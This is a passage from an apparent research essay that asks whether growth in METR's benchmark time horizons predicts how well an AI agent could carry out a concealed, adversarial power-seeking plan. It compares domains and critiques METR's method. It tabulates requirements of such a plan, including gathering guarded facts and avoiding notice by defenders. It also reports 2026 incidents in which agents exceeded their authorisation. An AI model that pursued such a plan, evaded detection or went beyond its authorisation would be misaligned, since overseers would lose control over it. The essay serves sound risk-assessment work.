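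Neither calculation covers the possibility that a plan's success rate has a ceiling below 50%. In the example with ten guarded facts, the agent could succeed at most 11% of the time, however good it became at the rest of the work. Such a plan has no 50% horizon, so the benchmark horizon could double many times without raising the success rate above 11%. To exceed that, the agent would have to get better at inferring the facts or at avoiding notice.

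### Computer use, driving and other domains

The best evidence on these gaps comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). METR applied its method to nine existing benchmarks and a different method to data on Tesla's driver-assistance software.

| Domain | 50% horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
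| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to the domains above |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not directly comparable | About 0.6 doublings a year |

Computer use here means operating websites and ordinary programs, often by looking at the screen and clicking. It fits the constant-factor argument well, because a factor of 40 to 100 corresponds to a delay of 21 to 27 months at a four-month doubling time, and METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind.

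The fit is weakly supported because OSWorld, the main computer-use benchmark, reported only overall scores, so METR had to assume that success fell with task length at the same rate as in its own suite. METR also warns that it had very few domains with short horizons and did not know whether such domains would catch up or stagnate. When METR repeated the 40-to-100 figure in January 2026, it was citing its July 2025 result. It has not published a newer comparison across domains, so the current size of the gap is unknown.

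More importantly, the cause of the gap was different. OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, and METR attributes the short horizons partly to poor perception. Better vision and more practice with a mouse can fix these problems, and the website doesn't change to stop an agent from finding its buttons. Computer use shows that a large gap can behave like a constant factor, but not that a gap due to missing or guarded information would.

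Driving horizons grew much more slowly, doubling every 20 months. If software horizons double every four months, the ratio of software to driving horizons grows about fivefold each year. Driving was also the only domain in the comparison that METR measured outside a benchmark, on real roads with other people acting unpredictably. The comparison can't show how much open environments slow growth, because driving differs in other ways too. The software is not a language-model agent, the measure is how long it drives between failures, and a developer may release improvements cautiously when mistakes can kill people. Driving also differs from adversarial settings because other drivers rarely try to conceal their intentions.

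In some domains, task length hardly predicted success. On a benchmark of questions about videos, the length of the relevant footage had little or no effect on how often a model answered correctly. METR suspects this is because longer videos do not require more steps. Guarded facts could also make length a poor predictor, but by making short tasks very hard.

### Is the factor constant?

METR's messiness analysis is the closest direct evidence for a constant factor, since success rose by similar amounts on messier and tidier tasks. However, the suite has very few short tasks with high messiness scores, so it is hard to separate the effect of messiness from the effect of length. The suite also has no tasks with an opponent who reacts to what the agent does.

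ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a gap can close faster than a constant factor would allow, since the best score on its standard setup rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. Such a rise would be surprising if the ability to discover hidden rules generally improved slowly. But nobody in the games tries to stop the player from learning the rules, and companies can practise on similar puzzles with automatic scoring. HiL-Bench's training experiment has the same limitation, because it improved an agent's questions but the answers came from a tool that never withheld them.

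Witkin argues that METR may overestimate growth even on its own tasks, because errors in human completion times are probably larger for long tasks. A specialist can save hours on a day's work but hardly anything on a one-minute task. Suppose a specialist would take one hour on a task rated at eight hours, but still a minute on a one-minute task. Going from the short task to the long one takes 8.9 doublings on METR's scale but only 5.9 on the specialist's, so a measured doubling time of four months would really be about six.

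A reader who replied to Witkin agreed with much of his criticism but thought he had missed the point of the graph. The reader argued that the exact times matter little if progress follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. That argument works if the error multiplies all the times by the same factor, but not if the factor grows with task length.

METR's own reply is stronger: in its January note, it reports that adding random errors to the human times barely changed the trend. The tasks also range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even errors that grow with length should not affect the doubling time much. METR concedes that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, which could distort estimates of how much growth accelerated in 2025. Witkin's objection therefore seems more serious for the recent four-month pace than for the long-run trend.

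The growth rate also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR revised its suite in January, it acknowledged that the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty and so reflected a slightly different trend (METR, 2026). In the independent reanalysis, four growth curves fit the data equally well but gave very different forecasts. Under one curve, the horizon reaches 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, while under another it could do so as early as mid-2028. If growth accelerates, a constant factor would cause a shorter delay than the table suggests, because the later doublings would come faster.

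In an adversarial setting, unlike in these domains, the task can get harder as agents improve, because defenders can improve too. Carlsmith expects power-seeking systems, if developers build them, to appear alongside many other AI systems that may help people manage the risk. If defenders gain as much from better AI as attackers do, an agent's success rate might not rise even as its benchmark horizon keeps doubling. If organisations are slow to adopt AI defences, the gap could shrink faster than a constant factor implies. The factor depends on both attackers and defenders, so there is no particular reason to expect it to stay constant.

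METR says it doesn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates. For concealed environments, researchers don't have even a first estimate of the horizon. Estimating a horizon takes tasks of several lengths with known human times, and estimating its growth takes results from successive models on comparable tasks. METR's suite has known human times, but its tasks don't involve concealment. Poker and Werewolf do, but neither has a scale of human working time. AISI's simulated network has a single estimated human time and no active defenders.

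### Which evaluation tests which requirement?

A long benchmark horizon is good evidence that a system can carry out long technical work once it has the goal and the necessary information, which is one requirement of an adversarial plan. Other evaluations test parts of the remaining requirements, mostly under easier conditions than the system would face in the open world.

| Requirement of the plan | Evaluations that bear on it | What they leave out |
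|---|---|---|
| Carrying out long technical work | METR's suite, MirrorCode | Hidden goals, guarded facts and opponents |
| Noticing that information is missing | Ambig-SWE, HiL-Bench | People who would refuse to answer or become suspicious |
| Working out how an unfamiliar environment behaves | ARC-AGI-3, MNIST-PRO | Lasting harm from a wrong move, and reactions to being explored |
| Predicting the side effects of an action | World of Workflows | People who change the rules in response |
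| Inferring what other actors want | CivWorldBench | Actors who know that someone is studying them |
| Dealing with deception | Werewolf, Diplomacy, Vending-Bench 2 | Unknown rules, and opponents who remember earlier runs |
| Finding a way through a technical system | AISI's simulated networks | Active defenders and penalties for raising an alarm |
| Gathering guarded facts without being noticed | None of these directly | – |
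| Having a propensity to attempt the plan | None of these directly | – |

In these tests, recent models do very well at long, precisely specified programming and at unfamiliar games, and some have taken over a whole simulated network. But the best models in CivWorldBench ranked other civilisations' traits only slightly better than chance. No single number could summarise both results, and a forecast based only on the time horizon would leave out the weaker one.

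Adding up separate scores would not solve the problem, because a plan can fail if any one requirement fails, just as a HiL-Bench task fails if one blocker goes unresolved. The requirements can also conflict, since exploring thoroughly helps an agent understand its environment but makes the agent easier to notice.

Rates from short tests are also hard to apply to longer plans. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks that record how often agents cross a boundary within a fixed number of steps. Suppose 30% of runs with a 50-step limit end in a violation. If the risk is the same at every step, 97% of runs with a 500-step limit would end in one (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If every violation comes from a misleading instruction at the start, the rate would stay at 30%. The 50-step benchmark would report 30% in either case. A test of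 whether an agent can avoid notice would have the same weakness. An agent that stayed hidden in 70% of short runs might do so in anywhere from 3% to 70% of the longer ones.

The same paper describes real incidents that leading developers disclosed from May to September 2026, in which agents went further than anyone had authorised. A United Nations scientific panel saw the largest case as an early sign that people could lose control of AI systems. These incidents are better evidence than any benchmark that agents can cross boundaries outside a designed task. But each report describes a single case, usually without a count of similar runs in which nothing happened, so we cannot use the reports to calculate the success rate on which the argument from time horizons depends.
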